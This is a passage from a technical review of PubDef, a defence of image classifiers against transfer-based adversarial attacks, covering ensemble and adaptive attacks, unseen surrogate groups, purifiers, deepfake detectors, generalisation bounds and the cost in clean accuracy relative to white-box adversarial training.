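To test it on CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues built three sets of four surrogates, each with one randomly chosen model from every source group. For each set, they averaged the four models' logits (the raw scores a network converts into probabilities) and ran all 11 algorithms on the average, producing 33 attacks in total. Sitawarin explains in his dissertation that they picked the best of the 33 separately for each image, which gives the attacker more freedom than in the main test.

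PubDef's accuracy was 91.7%, so the combined attacks did less damage than the best attack on a single surrogate, which left 88.6%. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the attack, but it leaves several stronger versions untested:

- Sitawarin and colleagues drew the surrogates at random. The single-surrogate attack had the benefit of the best choice among all 24, while only up to 12 models appeared in the three groups.
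- Averaging logits gives more influence to models whose raw scores are large. If the normal model in a group has much larger scores than the adversarially trained ones, the attack may in effect use only the normal model. In the researchers' experience, averaging losses or probabilities gives similar results, but these are also simple averages.
- Newer methods adjust each surrogate's influence during the attack. Sitawarin and colleagues leave these for future work.

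Each group also contained one model of each kind, as PubDef's training set did. An attacker could instead combine several models from whichever source group transfers best.

### Attacks that predate the defence

The 11 attack algorithms all predate PubDef. The attacker in the test knows about PubDef but can use this knowledge only to choose from the listed attacks. Security researchers usually ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or adjusts to exploit the particular defence. A defence can do well against every existing attack simply because nobody has yet tried to break it.

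Croce and colleagues agree that evaluating robustness generally requires adaptive attacks. They can use a standard set of attacks for most of their leaderboard because they restrict which networks may enter. A network must have usable gradients, give the same answer every time, and not run an optimisation procedure when it classifies an image. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks on individual networks.

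PubDef produces an ordinary network that meets all three conditions, but meeting them gives much less assurance in a transfer test. The leaderboard's standard attacks compute gradients on the defended network, so they search for its particular weaknesses even though the algorithm is always the same. A transfer attack from a fixed list uses no information about the target except in the final choice of the best attack.

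A defense can do well against a fixed list of attacks and still fail against new ones. Ensemble adversarial training did well against the 20 transfer attacks in its original test, but two years later Dong and colleagues fooled the released model most of the time with a new algorithm and ordinary surrogates. A similar failure is less likely for PubDef because it trains on multi-step attacks from more varied models and its test includes attacks that use momentum and blurred gradients, but the 264 attacks can't rule it out.

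Sitawarin and colleagues justify their choice of attacker by arguing that attacks under other threat models require much more expertise, and that operators can often stop those attacks by simpler means than hardening the classifier.

This argument is reasonable for leaving out attackers who send thousands of queries, but poor for keeping the list of algorithms fixed, because an attacker with little skill can download a newly published, better algorithm as easily as an old one. The newest algorithms in the test date from 2022, and researchers have published many since. PubDef's scores therefore measure its resistance to the methods of that time, and an operator would need to repeat the test as new ones appear.

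Adaptive attacks could reach unskilled attackers in the same way. A researcher could train their own PubDef network, use it to find the best layer for NA, number of steps and combination of public surrogates, and publish these settings. Anyone could then use them without training a model or sending any queries. The attack would stay within TAPM, but it would exploit knowledge of the defence in a way that none of the 264 attacks do.

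None of the 24 surrogates is a PubDef network. If somebody releases one for the same task, it becomes a public model that the attacker may use. In the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, adversarial examples from a copy trained the same way as the target lowered the target's accuracy much more than those from an ordinarily trained copy. A released PubDef network might therefore be a much better surrogate against other PubDef networks than any in the original test. The defender could add it to the source models and retrain, but the scores in the table don't show how well that would work.

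### Removing the perturbation first

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, also train on adversarial examples from several fixed models but leave the classifier unchanged. They put a second network in front of it that estimates the perturbation in each picture and subtracts it. An operator can protect an existing classifier this way without retraining it, but must run the second network on every input.

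The additional network, or purifier, is a U-Net, a standard design for turning one image into another. In the basic version, each round of training has four steps:

1. Craft adversarial examples on the target classifier, whose weights stay fixed.
2. Mix them with clean images.
3. Let the purifier estimate the perturbation in each image, and subtract the estimate.
4. Give the results to the classifier, and adjust the purifier to make the correct labels more likely.

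The last step matters because the purifier succeeds if the classifier gives the right answer, even if the purified image differs from the original. Training on the clean images teaches the purifier not to damage unaltered ones.

A purifier that trains on only one model's perturbations does much worse when the attacker uses a different surrogate. MAPE therefore switches between several pretrained models, as PubDef's Random scheme does, but with a more elaborate rule. If model $i$ supplied the examples for the current batch, the chance that model $j$ supplies the next one is proportional to

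$$P_{\text{diff}}^{(i,j)} \times P_{\text{neg}}^{(j)}.$$

The first factor favours a model that differs from the current one. MAPE measures this difference by the Wasserstein distance between the two models' output scores on the same dataset. This distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution of scores into the other. The second factor, called negative momentum, adjusts for how much the schedule has already used each model.

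For example, suppose the current model is A, and the first factor is 0.3 for B and 0.7 for C. If C has supplied many recent batches, the second factor might be 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The products are 0.18 and 0.28, so the schedule picks B with probability 39% and C with probability 61%.

PubDef instead distinguishes models by how they were trained. Its ablations support that choice, at least on CIFAR-10, where leaving out the corruption-robust source lowered adversarial accuracy by 31.7 points. Output scores may be a less reliable guide, because two models can produce similar scores on clean images and still have different adversarial weaknesses. However, MAPE's rule doesn't require anyone to sort the models into groups.

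With ResNet-34 as the target, Liu and colleagues report an average defence rate just above 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and just above 71.5% on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller dataset drawn from ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure isn't directly comparable with PubDef's 88.6%, because it is an average over attacks and PubDef's is the score under the worst one. These two measures can differ greatly for this type of defence. The denoiser that won the 2017 competition worked in a similar way, and it had an excellent average but only 11.8% accuracy under its worst attack. MAPE may well avoid such a fall, since it trains on more varied examples than a single-source purifier. Checking this and comparing MAPE directly with PubDef would require its lowest score over the same surrogates and algorithms.

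## Robustness to surrogates not seen in training

A surrogate not seen in training may be a public model similar to one of the source models, a public model trained in a way that none of the source models were, or a private model trained by the attacker. TAPM rules out the private case. Sitawarin and colleagues tested the two public cases, mostly on CIFAR-10. PubDef lost almost nothing against new surrogates similar to its source models, but as much as 32 points against those trained in a different way.

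### New models of a familiar kind

The table shows how PubDef's adversarial accuracy, in per cent, falls as the attacker moves from the three or four attacks used in training to all 264.

| Surrogates | Algorithms | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source models only | PGD | 90.3 | 52.6 | 70.6 |
| All 24 | PGD | 90.3 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
| Source models only | All 11 | 90.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 |
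| All 24 | All 11 | 88.6 | 50.8 | 63.0 |

Sitawarin and colleagues label the rows "seen" and "unseen". So many scores repeat exactly that each row must include the attacks PubDef trained on, and this report labels the rows on that basis.

PubDef's accuracy is lower against all attacks than against those it trained on, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. New surrogates account for little of this drop. With PGD as the only algorithm, they lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on ImageNet and not at all on the other two datasets. New algorithms lowered accuracy more, even when used with surrogates that PubDef had trained on. On ImageNet, new algorithms with those surrogates account for the whole 7.6 points, so the ordinary ResNet-50 used in the most damaging attack was probably one of PubDef's source models.

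On CIFAR-100, the generalisation gap is small partly because PubDef is already weak against the attacks it trained on. It classifies 76.2% of unaltered test images correctly but only 52.6% under its three training attacks, and the other 261 attacks lower accuracy by only another 1.8 points.

The small gain from adding source models supports the same conclusion. With all 24 in training, which left the attacker no unseen model, adversarial accuracy was only about one point higher. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the MAPE purifier, likewise argue that the value of an extra source model depends on how much it differs from the earlier ones.

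### Leaving out a whole group

Sitawarin and colleagues tested robustness to unfamiliar kinds of surrogate by leaving one source group at a time out of training on CIFAR-10 and keeping all 24 surrogates in the test.

| Group left out of training | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | |
| Normal | 83.4 | 5.2 |
| ℓ∞-adversarial | 80.6 | 8.0 |
| ℓ2-adversarial | 60.1 | 28.5 |
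| Corruption-robust | 56.9 | 31.7 |

In every case, the most damaging attack came from the group left out of training. Without the ℓ2 or the corruption-robust source, PubDef did worse than white-box adversarial training, which scored 68.8%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, too little for a defender to notice the problem.

Removing a group also reduces the number of source models from four to three, which could explain part of the loss. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore added a second model from one of the remaining groups, tried all three choices, and reported the best. The pattern was the same, although leaving out the corruption-robust group caused a noticeably smaller loss than before. They also trained 64 networks on randomly chosen sources from one to four groups. The ℓ2 and corruption-robust groups again mattered most, and networks trained with an ℓ2 source did much better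 than the rest.

These results are the best available evidence of how PubDef would handle a new kind of public model. If a defender had built PubDef before anyone released corruption-robust networks, it would have performed very well against every surrogate then available, but attacks from the first corruption-robust network could have cut its accuracy to 57%. If ℓ∞-adversarial models had been released later instead, its accuracy would have fallen by only 8 points. Four groups are too few to tell which outcome is more typical.

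The same problem may already affect the other two datasets, where PubDef was neither trained nor tested against ℓ2-adversarial models. An attacker who finds such a model could use it as a surrogate.

### Why some groups protect against others

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained four networks on a single source model each. None came close to the full defence, but the networks trained on the ℓ2 source and the corruption-robust source each had more than 55% accuracy under the most damaging attack. That is about as good as a network trained on three source models, none of them corruption-robust.

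Networks trained on a single source were sometimes robust to other groups of surrogates too. Training on the ℓ2 source gave over 80% accuracy against ℓ∞ surrogates, and training on the corruption-robust source gave over 80% against normal ones. The protection did not always work in reverse, since training on the ℓ∞ source did little against ℓ2 surrogates.

This explains the ablation table fairly well. Without the normal source, the defender still has the corruption-robust one, which covers most of the same attacks, and without the ℓ∞ source, the defender still has the ℓ2 one. No other source makes up for losing the ℓ2 or corruption-robust source. If this explanation is right, a network trained on just those two should do nearly as well as one trained on all four, but the published averages don't show that pair's result separately.

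Sitawarin and colleagues describe the adversarial examples from normal and ℓ∞ models as "subsets" of those from the other two groups, but they do not know why. The reason can't simply be that the more useful sources produce stronger attacks, because ℓ∞ surrogates tended to do the most damage to PubDef, though only by a small margin on CIFAR-10.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, on average, defended surrogates work better than undefended ones against defended targets, while undefended surrogates work better against undefended targets. A PubDef network is defended, so defended surrogates probably threaten it more.

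### Choosing source models at random

On CIFAR-10, PubDef scored 62.9% with four randomly drawn source models, 5.9 points below white-box adversarial training. With one source model drawn at random from each group, it scored 77.3%, 8.5 points above the same baseline.

The ablations suggest why the unrestricted draw did so badly. The published description of the draw is inconsistent, but the quoted 7% chance of covering every group fits a draw in which all 24 models are equally likely. In such a draw, half the models are normal, and the chance of missing the ℓ2 group, the corruption-robust group or both is

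$$2 \times \frac{\binom{20}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}} - \frac{\binom{16}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}} \approx 0.74.$$

If those 74% of draws scored about 58%, as in the ablations, and the rest scored 77.3%, the average would be 63%, almost exactly the observed figure. The match is partly luck, because some draws missed both groups and the ablations used better source models. But it suggests that missing groups can account for most of the 14-point difference between the two kinds of random draw.

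PubDef's good result against new surrogates of a familiar kind depends partly on which model is chosen from each group, which makes a difference of another 11 points. PubDef loses only 1.7 points to unseen attacks when its sources are the most robust models in their groups. A defender with access to only a few public models, and not the best ones, should expect a larger loss.

These results do not clearly hold on CIFAR-100, where both kinds of random draw scored about 44%. That is 11 points above the published white-box baseline but slightly below the rough estimate of 47% for a private copy of that baseline, so choosing sources at random may give no advantage on this dataset.

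### A test on deepfake detectors

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) asked similar questions about networks that classify pictures of faces as real or fake. They trained five detectors with different designs on examples from three attack algorithms: PGD, the single-step FGSM, and FPBA, which also alters an image's frequency content. Perturbations were bounded by 9/255. They generated all attacks using undefended detectors, and a fifth of each defended detector's training images were adversarial.

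The table gives the average success rate (%) over the three algorithms when the surrogate and the target had different architectures. The original dataset is the one used to train the detectors.

| Training | Original dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 68.7 | 55.8 |
| PGD examples from the target's own architecture | 34.2 | 59.9 |
| PGD examples from several architectures | 14.4 | 54.1 |
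| All three algorithms, several architectures | 6.2 | 57.0 |

On the original dataset, training on several architectures cut the attack success rate from 34.2% to 14.4%. But these detectors had trained on the same surrogates the attackers used, so the 14.4% measures robustness only to surrogates seen in training. The experiment did not test whether the protection extends to a sixth, held-out architecture.

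New attack algorithms were a much bigger problem for these detectors than for PubDef. When detectors were trained on PGD examples from their own architecture, such examples fooled them at most 0.3% of the time. FGSM examples from the same surrogates fooled four of the five detectors between 24% and 43% of the time, even though FGSM is usually the weaker attack. When Serrano and colleagues trained on two of the three algorithms and tested on the third, attacks from other architectures succeeded 39–40% of the time, whichever algorithm they left out.

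The defence hardly helped on images from a different dataset, partly because the detectors are much less accurate there even on clean images, and the attack success rate counts every attacked image that a detector gets wrong. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors overfitted to the particular traces that the training attacks left.

PubDef may avoid this kind of overfitting because it trains on more varied sources, with several versions of each example and more PGD steps. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these matters. Their scores also differ, since Serrano and colleagues average over attacks, while Sitawarin and colleagues report the worst result.

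### Do the attacks share a few directions?

Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef generalises well because transferred perturbations occupy only a small part of the space around an image. A white-box attacker can change a CIFAR-10 picture in 3,072 independent directions, one for each colour value, but the 264 transfer attacks on a picture can span at most 264. If the attacks cluster in even fewer directions, a network that learns to resist a handful of them would learn most of what it needs to resist the rest. This would be consistent with the work of Tramèr and colleagues, who found roughly 25 shared directions for two simple digit classifiers.

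The idea could fail in two ways if the attacks do not cluster. The network may overfit to the attacks used in training, as the deepfake detectors seem to have done. Or training on transferred examples may push it to resist every change within the bound, which would bring the same drawbacks as white-box adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues think the network does overfit on some images, which would explain the small loss against unseen attacks.

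They first tested the idea by measuring the cosine of the angle between pairs of perturbations of the same image, averaged over the CIFAR-10 test set. A cosine of 1 means the two perturbations point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The average was 0.23 within the ℓ∞ group, 0.24 within the ℓ2 group, 0.17 between those two groups, and only 0.04 within the normal group.

If each perturbation moves every colour value up or down by the full amount allowed, a cosine of 0.23 means that two perturbations move about 62% of the values in the same direction. A cosine of 0.04 means 52%, compared with 50% by chance. So even the most similar groups share only a modest part of their perturbations, and normal models share almost none.

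The group averages are also hard to compare because they appear to include pairs of attacks that use different algorithms on the same surrogate, which we would expect to be similar. The ℓ∞ group has four surrogates and 11 algorithms, so 23% of its pairs share a surrogate. The normal group has 12 surrogates, so under 8% do. If same-surrogate pairs had a cosine of 0.5 and all other pairs were perpendicular, the average would be 0.12 for the ℓ∞ group and 0.04 for the normal group. That would account for half of the ℓ∞ figure and all of the normal one.

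The cosine similarity of 0.17 between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups is better evidence, because each pair compares attacks from two different surrogates. It fits the finding that an ℓ2 source protects against ℓ∞ surrogates. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain why an ℓ∞ source protects so little against ℓ2 surrogates.

The second test was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Sitawarin and colleagues applied it to the adversarial examples made from three randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. In each of the three robust groups, the first direction accounted for about 20% of the variation. In the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups, about 15 directions accounted for 90%.

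Fifteen directions out of 3,072 is less remarkable than it sounds, because each of those groups contains only 44 examples per image, which can vary in at most 43 directions. Still, reaching 90% would take about 39 directions if the examples were spread evenly, so there is some clustering. We can't tell how much of it comes from different surrogates sharing directions and how much from 11 related algorithms running on the same four models. Adding more surrogates would help separate the two, because the number of directions should level off if the attacks share a small space.

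Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that neither test explains why PubDef resists normal surrogates it did not train on. They suggest that the normal group has a low cosine because it contains more models and more varied ones, which may be right but does not explain the robustness. The perturbations could still lie on a low-dimensional curved surface, which neither test would detect. Or they could have similar effects on a network's internal features even when the pixel changes look unrelated.

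Many attacks could also lie outside any small shared space. In their work on ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues took 500 ImageNet pictures and searched for mutually perpendicular changes that each fooled an undefended Inception v3. For 30% of the pictures, they found more than 50. They computed these changes from the network's own gradients, so the count is weak evidence of how many directions surrogates can find. But a new algorithm or kind of surrogate could push an image in a direction that current attacks miss.

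### A bound on future attackers

The same paper by Tramèr and colleagues contains the one formal result on unseen surrogates. It treats the problem as domain adaptation, in which a model trains on data from some sources and must then work on data from another. Here each training source consists of adversarial examples from one fixed model, and the new data come from a future attacker.

In words, the theorem says that a network that resists the attacks it trained on also has limited error against a future attacker, provided that this attacker is not "much stronger", on average, than the ones in training. With high probability,

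$$\text{future error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \text{discrepancy} + \text{sampling terms}.$$

The sampling terms shrink as the number of training examples grows. The discrepancy measures how different the future attack is. For one training attack $A_i$ and the future attack $A^*$, it is

$$\sup_{h_1, h_2} \Big|\Pr_{A_i}[h_1(x) = h_2(x)] - \Pr_{A^*}[h_1(x) = h_2(x)]\Big|,$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are any two classifiers that the defender could have trained. The theorem uses the average of this quantity over all the training attacks.

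For example, suppose two classifiers agree on 95% of images under a training attack but on 65% under the new one. The discrepancy for that training attack is then at least 0.30. If the average discrepancy over all training attacks is also 0.30 and the training error is 10%, the theorem's upper bound on error under the new attack is 40% plus the sampling terms.

The condition is stricter than "not much stronger" suggests, because the formula measures difference rather than strength. Even a weaker attack can violate the condition if classifiers respond to it differently, as the deepfake detectors did to FGSM. The theorem does not depend on where the attack comes from, so it would also apply to a private surrogate, or to changes larger than the usual bound, if the discrepancy were small.

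The discrepancy is unlikely to be small for large networks, because a flexible enough network could learn to tell one surrogate's perturbations from another's. Two such networks could agree on every example from the first surrogate and disagree on every example from the second, which would make the discrepancy 1 and the bound useless.

The average is also a poor match for how PubDef behaves. If a future attack has a discrepancy of 0.4 from each of three training attacks, adding a fourth identical to it lowers the average only to 0.3. But on CIFAR-10, adding the missing ℓ2 source raised accuracy from 60.1% to 88.6%. A bound based on the closest training attack would describe this gain better.

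A defender cannot calculate the discrepancy in advance because it depends on an attack that does not exist yet. Tramèr and colleagues write that stronger guarantees seem out of reach for tasks the size of ImageNet, and they tested with held-out surrogates instead.

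## What the defence costs in clean accuracy

PubDef improves accuracy only on attacked images, and it may reduce accuracy on all the others. Sitawarin and colleagues call the gain in robustness "(almost) free". The table gives clean accuracy, in per cent, for the networks they compared.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 76.2 | 78.6 |
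| White-box adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 |

The description "almost free" fits CIFAR-10 well. PubDef loses 0.2 points of clean accuracy there, or 20 of the 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. On CIFAR-100 it loses 5.3 points and makes over a quarter more mistakes on clean images than the undefended network. On ImageNet it loses 1.8 points and makes about a tenth more mistakes. White-box adversarial training loses far more on every dataset: 11.0 points on CIFAR-10, where it quadruples the error rate, 12.7 on CIFAR-100 and 17.4 on ImageNet.

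The size of the loss also depends on how accurate the undefended network is. Croce and colleagues list an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76.5% on ImageNet, two points below PubDef's ResNet-50, which probably benefits from CutMix and other augmentations. The CIFAR-100 loss, however, doesn't come from an unusually strong reference. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 80.75% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a slightly smaller network than PubDef's.

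Defending only against transfer attacks does not guarantee a small loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, the TRS ensemble had a clean accuracy of 90.7%, DVERGE 88.6% and Frozen TRS 86.1%. Frozen TRS therefore lost about as much clean accuracy as white-box adversarial training and gave less protection.

### Weighting schemes and source models

The choice of weighting scheme matters most on CIFAR-100. The table again gives clean accuracy in per cent.

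| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.1 | 76.2 | 79.0 |
| All | 96.0 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
| Top-1 | 95.3 | 73.9 | 78.2 |
| Top-2 | 95.8 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
| DynamicAcc | 95.2 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| DynamicLoss | 95.6 | 73.8 | 78.6 |

Random has the highest clean accuracy of the schemes on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100 it loses 5.3 points, compared with 7 to 8 for the other schemes. The difference can't come from the assumed attacker, because All assumes the same one. Random's noisier updates may help the network generalise, but one run per scheme isn't enough to tell.

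Adding source models doesn't improve clean accuracy. When Sitawarin and colleagues increased the number of sources from 4 to 8, 12 or 24 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. It barely changed in a separate experiment with one to four randomly chosen sources. The number of stored versions of each training image also made no visible difference.

The 96.1% is the best clean accuracy among the published CIFAR-10 variants. Networks with one source group missing scored 94.9% to 95.4%, and those with random sources averaged 95.0% to 95.2%. A defender who repeats the method would probably lose up to about one point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is still small.

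### Why protecting a few points should cost less

The goal of white-box adversarial training is to keep the label constant everywhere within the perturbation bound, which is a 3,072-dimensional box for a CIFAR-10 image. PubDef trains on at most 16 points in that box, and TAPM's attacker can reach only a few hundred points.

Let $C_D(a)$ be the highest clean accuracy of any network that keeps adversarial accuracy of at least $a$ against a set $D$ of permitted changes:

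$$C_D(a) = \sup_\theta \{\,\text{clean}(\theta) : \text{adv}_D(\theta) \ge a\,\}.$$

If $B$ is the whole box and $T$ is the short list of transferred changes, every network that reaches accuracy $a$ against $B$ also reaches it against $T$. The defender therefore has at least as many networks to choose from against $T$, so $C_T(a) \ge C_B(a)$. This inequality applies to the best possible networks, which training may not find, and doesn't show how large the difference is.

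Suppose again that images are dots on a sheet of paper, with a dog's dot just to the left of a cat's, and that attacks computed on every surrogate move the cat's dot to the right. A white-box defender who labels the whole disc around the cat's dot "cat" may misclassify the dog. A defender who trains on transferred examples needs that label only at the few places on the right where the attacks move the cat's dot.

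White-box PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so PubDef evidently does not protect the whole box around an image. Frozen TRS's large loss of clean accuracy also fits this explanation, because its penalty on steep gradients restricts the network in every direction, not only in the directions that surrogate-based attacks use.

PubDef trains on both unaltered and altered images, while the method of Mądry and colleagues trains only on altered ones. This difference probably explains little of the gap in clean accuracy, because Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that white-box adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy when they mixed unaltered images into each batch.

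### Can a network be both robust and accurate?

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss may be unavoidable, however good the training method. They prove it for an artificial task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

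With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is almost useless on its own, since its mean is 0.03 or −0.03 and its standard deviation is 1. But the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for high clean accuracy will rely on the weak features.

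An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes them look exactly like those of the other class. The classifier that uses this average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

The theorem covers every classifier. If its clean accuracy is $1 - \delta$ and the attacker may change each feature by at least $2\eta$, then

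$$\text{adversarial accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs that the classifier cannot tell apart. After the attack, 95% of the "+1" inputs have a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of "−1". Among unaltered "−1" inputs, 5% have the same combination because their strong feature is wrong. The classifier must give both groups the same answer, and "+1" is right for the attacked group but wrong for the unaltered one. Giving up one point of clean accuracy therefore raises adversarial accuracy by at most 95/5 = 19 points.

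This attack needs no knowledge of the classifier. Tsipras and colleagues point out that it would transfer between any classifiers that had learned the weak features, and suggest that this may explain transferability. If so, the same limit would apply to a defence against transfer attacks. But if CIFAR-10 worked this way, narrowing the threat model to TAPM would not have let PubDef defend against these attacks with so little loss of clean accuracy.

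A defender could escape the limit if the attack always overshoots. Suppose the bound is 0.12 and the surrogate's attack uses all of it, moving the average from 0.03 to −0.09, a value that ordinary inputs almost never have. A network trained on such examples could learn that −0.09 means "+1" and classify both ordinary and attacked inputs correctly almost every time. An attacker who used only half of the bound would still fool it. Attacking PubDef with smaller perturbations than it trained on would show whether it relies on a similar shortcut.

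Experiments on real data give the theory some support. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier trained on handwritten digits relied even on weakly predictive pixels. Removing these pixels before normal training made it robust without any adversarial examples, and putting them back raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. They also found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy when they used the full datasets but improved it when there were few training images, especially on the digits.

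### The reply from separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes do not overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. This equals 54 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, while the usual attack can change each colour value by at most 8. In a reduced version of ImageNet, after they removed a few duplicates and noisy pictures, the minimum difference was 0.180 and the perturbation bound was 0.005.

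They then prove that separation is enough for a perfect classifier. Let $X_i$ be the set of all possible images of class $i$, and suppose that any two of these sets are at least $2r$ apart. Give each input the label of the nearest set:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \,\text{dist}(x, X_i).$$

If an attacker moves an image of a cat by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from the set of cats and more than $r$ from every dog, so the classifier labels it correctly with or without the attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the conflict between accuracy and robustness, and that it is not inherent in image classification. Their theorem does not apply to the artificial task because that task's features have normal distributions, which extend without limit, so its two classes overlap.

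I don't think the distance measurements settle the dispute. The theorem depends on the distances between all possible images, while Yang and colleagues measured a finite sample. A finite sample from the artificial task would also look well separated, even though no classifier for that task can be both robust and highly accurate. Two random inputs with 10,000 weak features typically differ by 5 or more in at least one of them, and the attacker can change each feature by only 0.06. With thousands of values per image, a large maximum difference between two images is almost guaranteed.

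Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on new images. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets, and they built example networks to show that robust, accurate classifiers exist for some of these datasets. But this does not mean that any training method can find such a classifier from 50,000 pictures.

Their training experiments are better evidence. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies as percentages. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises the network when a small change to an image sharply changes its output.

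| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | PGD, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| White-box adversarial | 99.8 | 83.5 | 43.5 |
| TRADES, strongest penalty | 98.9 | 84.5 | 48.6 |

The adversarially trained network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, and about 93% of them even under attack. It can therefore be both accurate and robust on images it has seen. Its accuracy drops on new images, so the difficulty is in generalising.

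Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the lost clean accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of one robust method from 92.4% to 95.2%, close to the 96.7% of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of the robust methods by at most 1.7 points, which left most of the gap with ordinary training.

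Neither group tested its explanation on a defence that trains on transferred examples. Sitawarin and colleagues use a drawing to illustrate the idea of protecting fewer points, and they measure how similar the attacks are, but these measurements don't show what causes the loss of clean accuracy.

PubDef's losses in clean accuracy are at least consistent with a generalisation problem, since they are larger on datasets with fewer training images per class. PubDef loses 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, 1.8 on ImageNet, which has about 1,300, and 5.3 on CIFAR-100, which has 500. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, especially as the perturbation bound on ImageNet is half that on the other two. A better test would be to train PubDef on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and compare it with an undefended network trained on the same images.

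### Better white-box training

The white-box baselines in the PubDef comparison perform well below the best networks now available. The next table shows some alternatives on RobustBench in spring 2026, with accuracies in per cent. The last column is PubDef's clean accuracy minus each network's, in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Clean | White-box | PubDef's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
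| WideResNet-34-10, PubDef's baseline | 85.3 | 58.0 | 10.8 |
| WideResNet-34-10, 2022 | 88.7 | 57.8 | 7.4 |
| WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.7 | 73.7 | 2.4 |
| MixedNUTS, two networks | 95.2 | 69.7 | 0.9 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | |
| WideResNet-34-10, PubDef's baseline | 68.8 | 31.9 | 7.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 75.2 | 42.7 | 1.0 |
| MixedNUTS, two networks | 83.1 | 41.8 | −6.9 |
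| **ImageNet** | | | |
| ResNet-50, PubDef's baseline | 64.0 | 35.0 | 14.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T with a modified first stage | 72.7 | 49.5 | 5.9 |
| Swin-L, a large transformer | 78.6 | 59.7 | 0.0 |
| MixedNUTS, two networks | 81.5 | 58.5 | −2.9 |

The leaderboard gives the ImageNet baseline one point more than the PubDef paper does, probably because it tests on a sample of the pictures.

PubDef's lead in clean accuracy has almost disappeared, but mainly because the other networks are larger. WideResNet-94-16 has between seven and eight times as many weights as PubDef's network, and Swin-L has about eight times as many as ResNet-50. The two best single networks for the CIFAR datasets were also trained on millions of generated images. Among networks of PubDef's size trained without extra data, the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at comparable robustness is still 88.7%, reached in 2022. On ImageNet,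 ConvNeXt-T is about as large as ResNet-50 and closes more than half of the gap through a newer design and better training.

MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary, more accurate one, without further training either. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet is higher than even that of PubDef's undefended reference networks, but it runs two large networks on every input. For CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a related method that adds a small network to control the mixing. That method reaches 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% accuracy under white-box attack.

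These results also change the comparison under transfer attacks. If transfer attacks again reduce accuracy by about 60% as much as white-box attacks do, a private copy of the Swin-L would keep about 67% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with PubDef's 63.0%, and a private copy of the WideResNet-70-16 would keep about 56% on CIFAR-100, against PubDef's 50.8%. On those two datasets, an operator who can run the larger network may get more protection at about the same clean accuracy, and would keep most of that protection if the weights leaked.

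A larger robust network is still less accurate than an undefended network of the same size. Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary model with the same architecture had a published score, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

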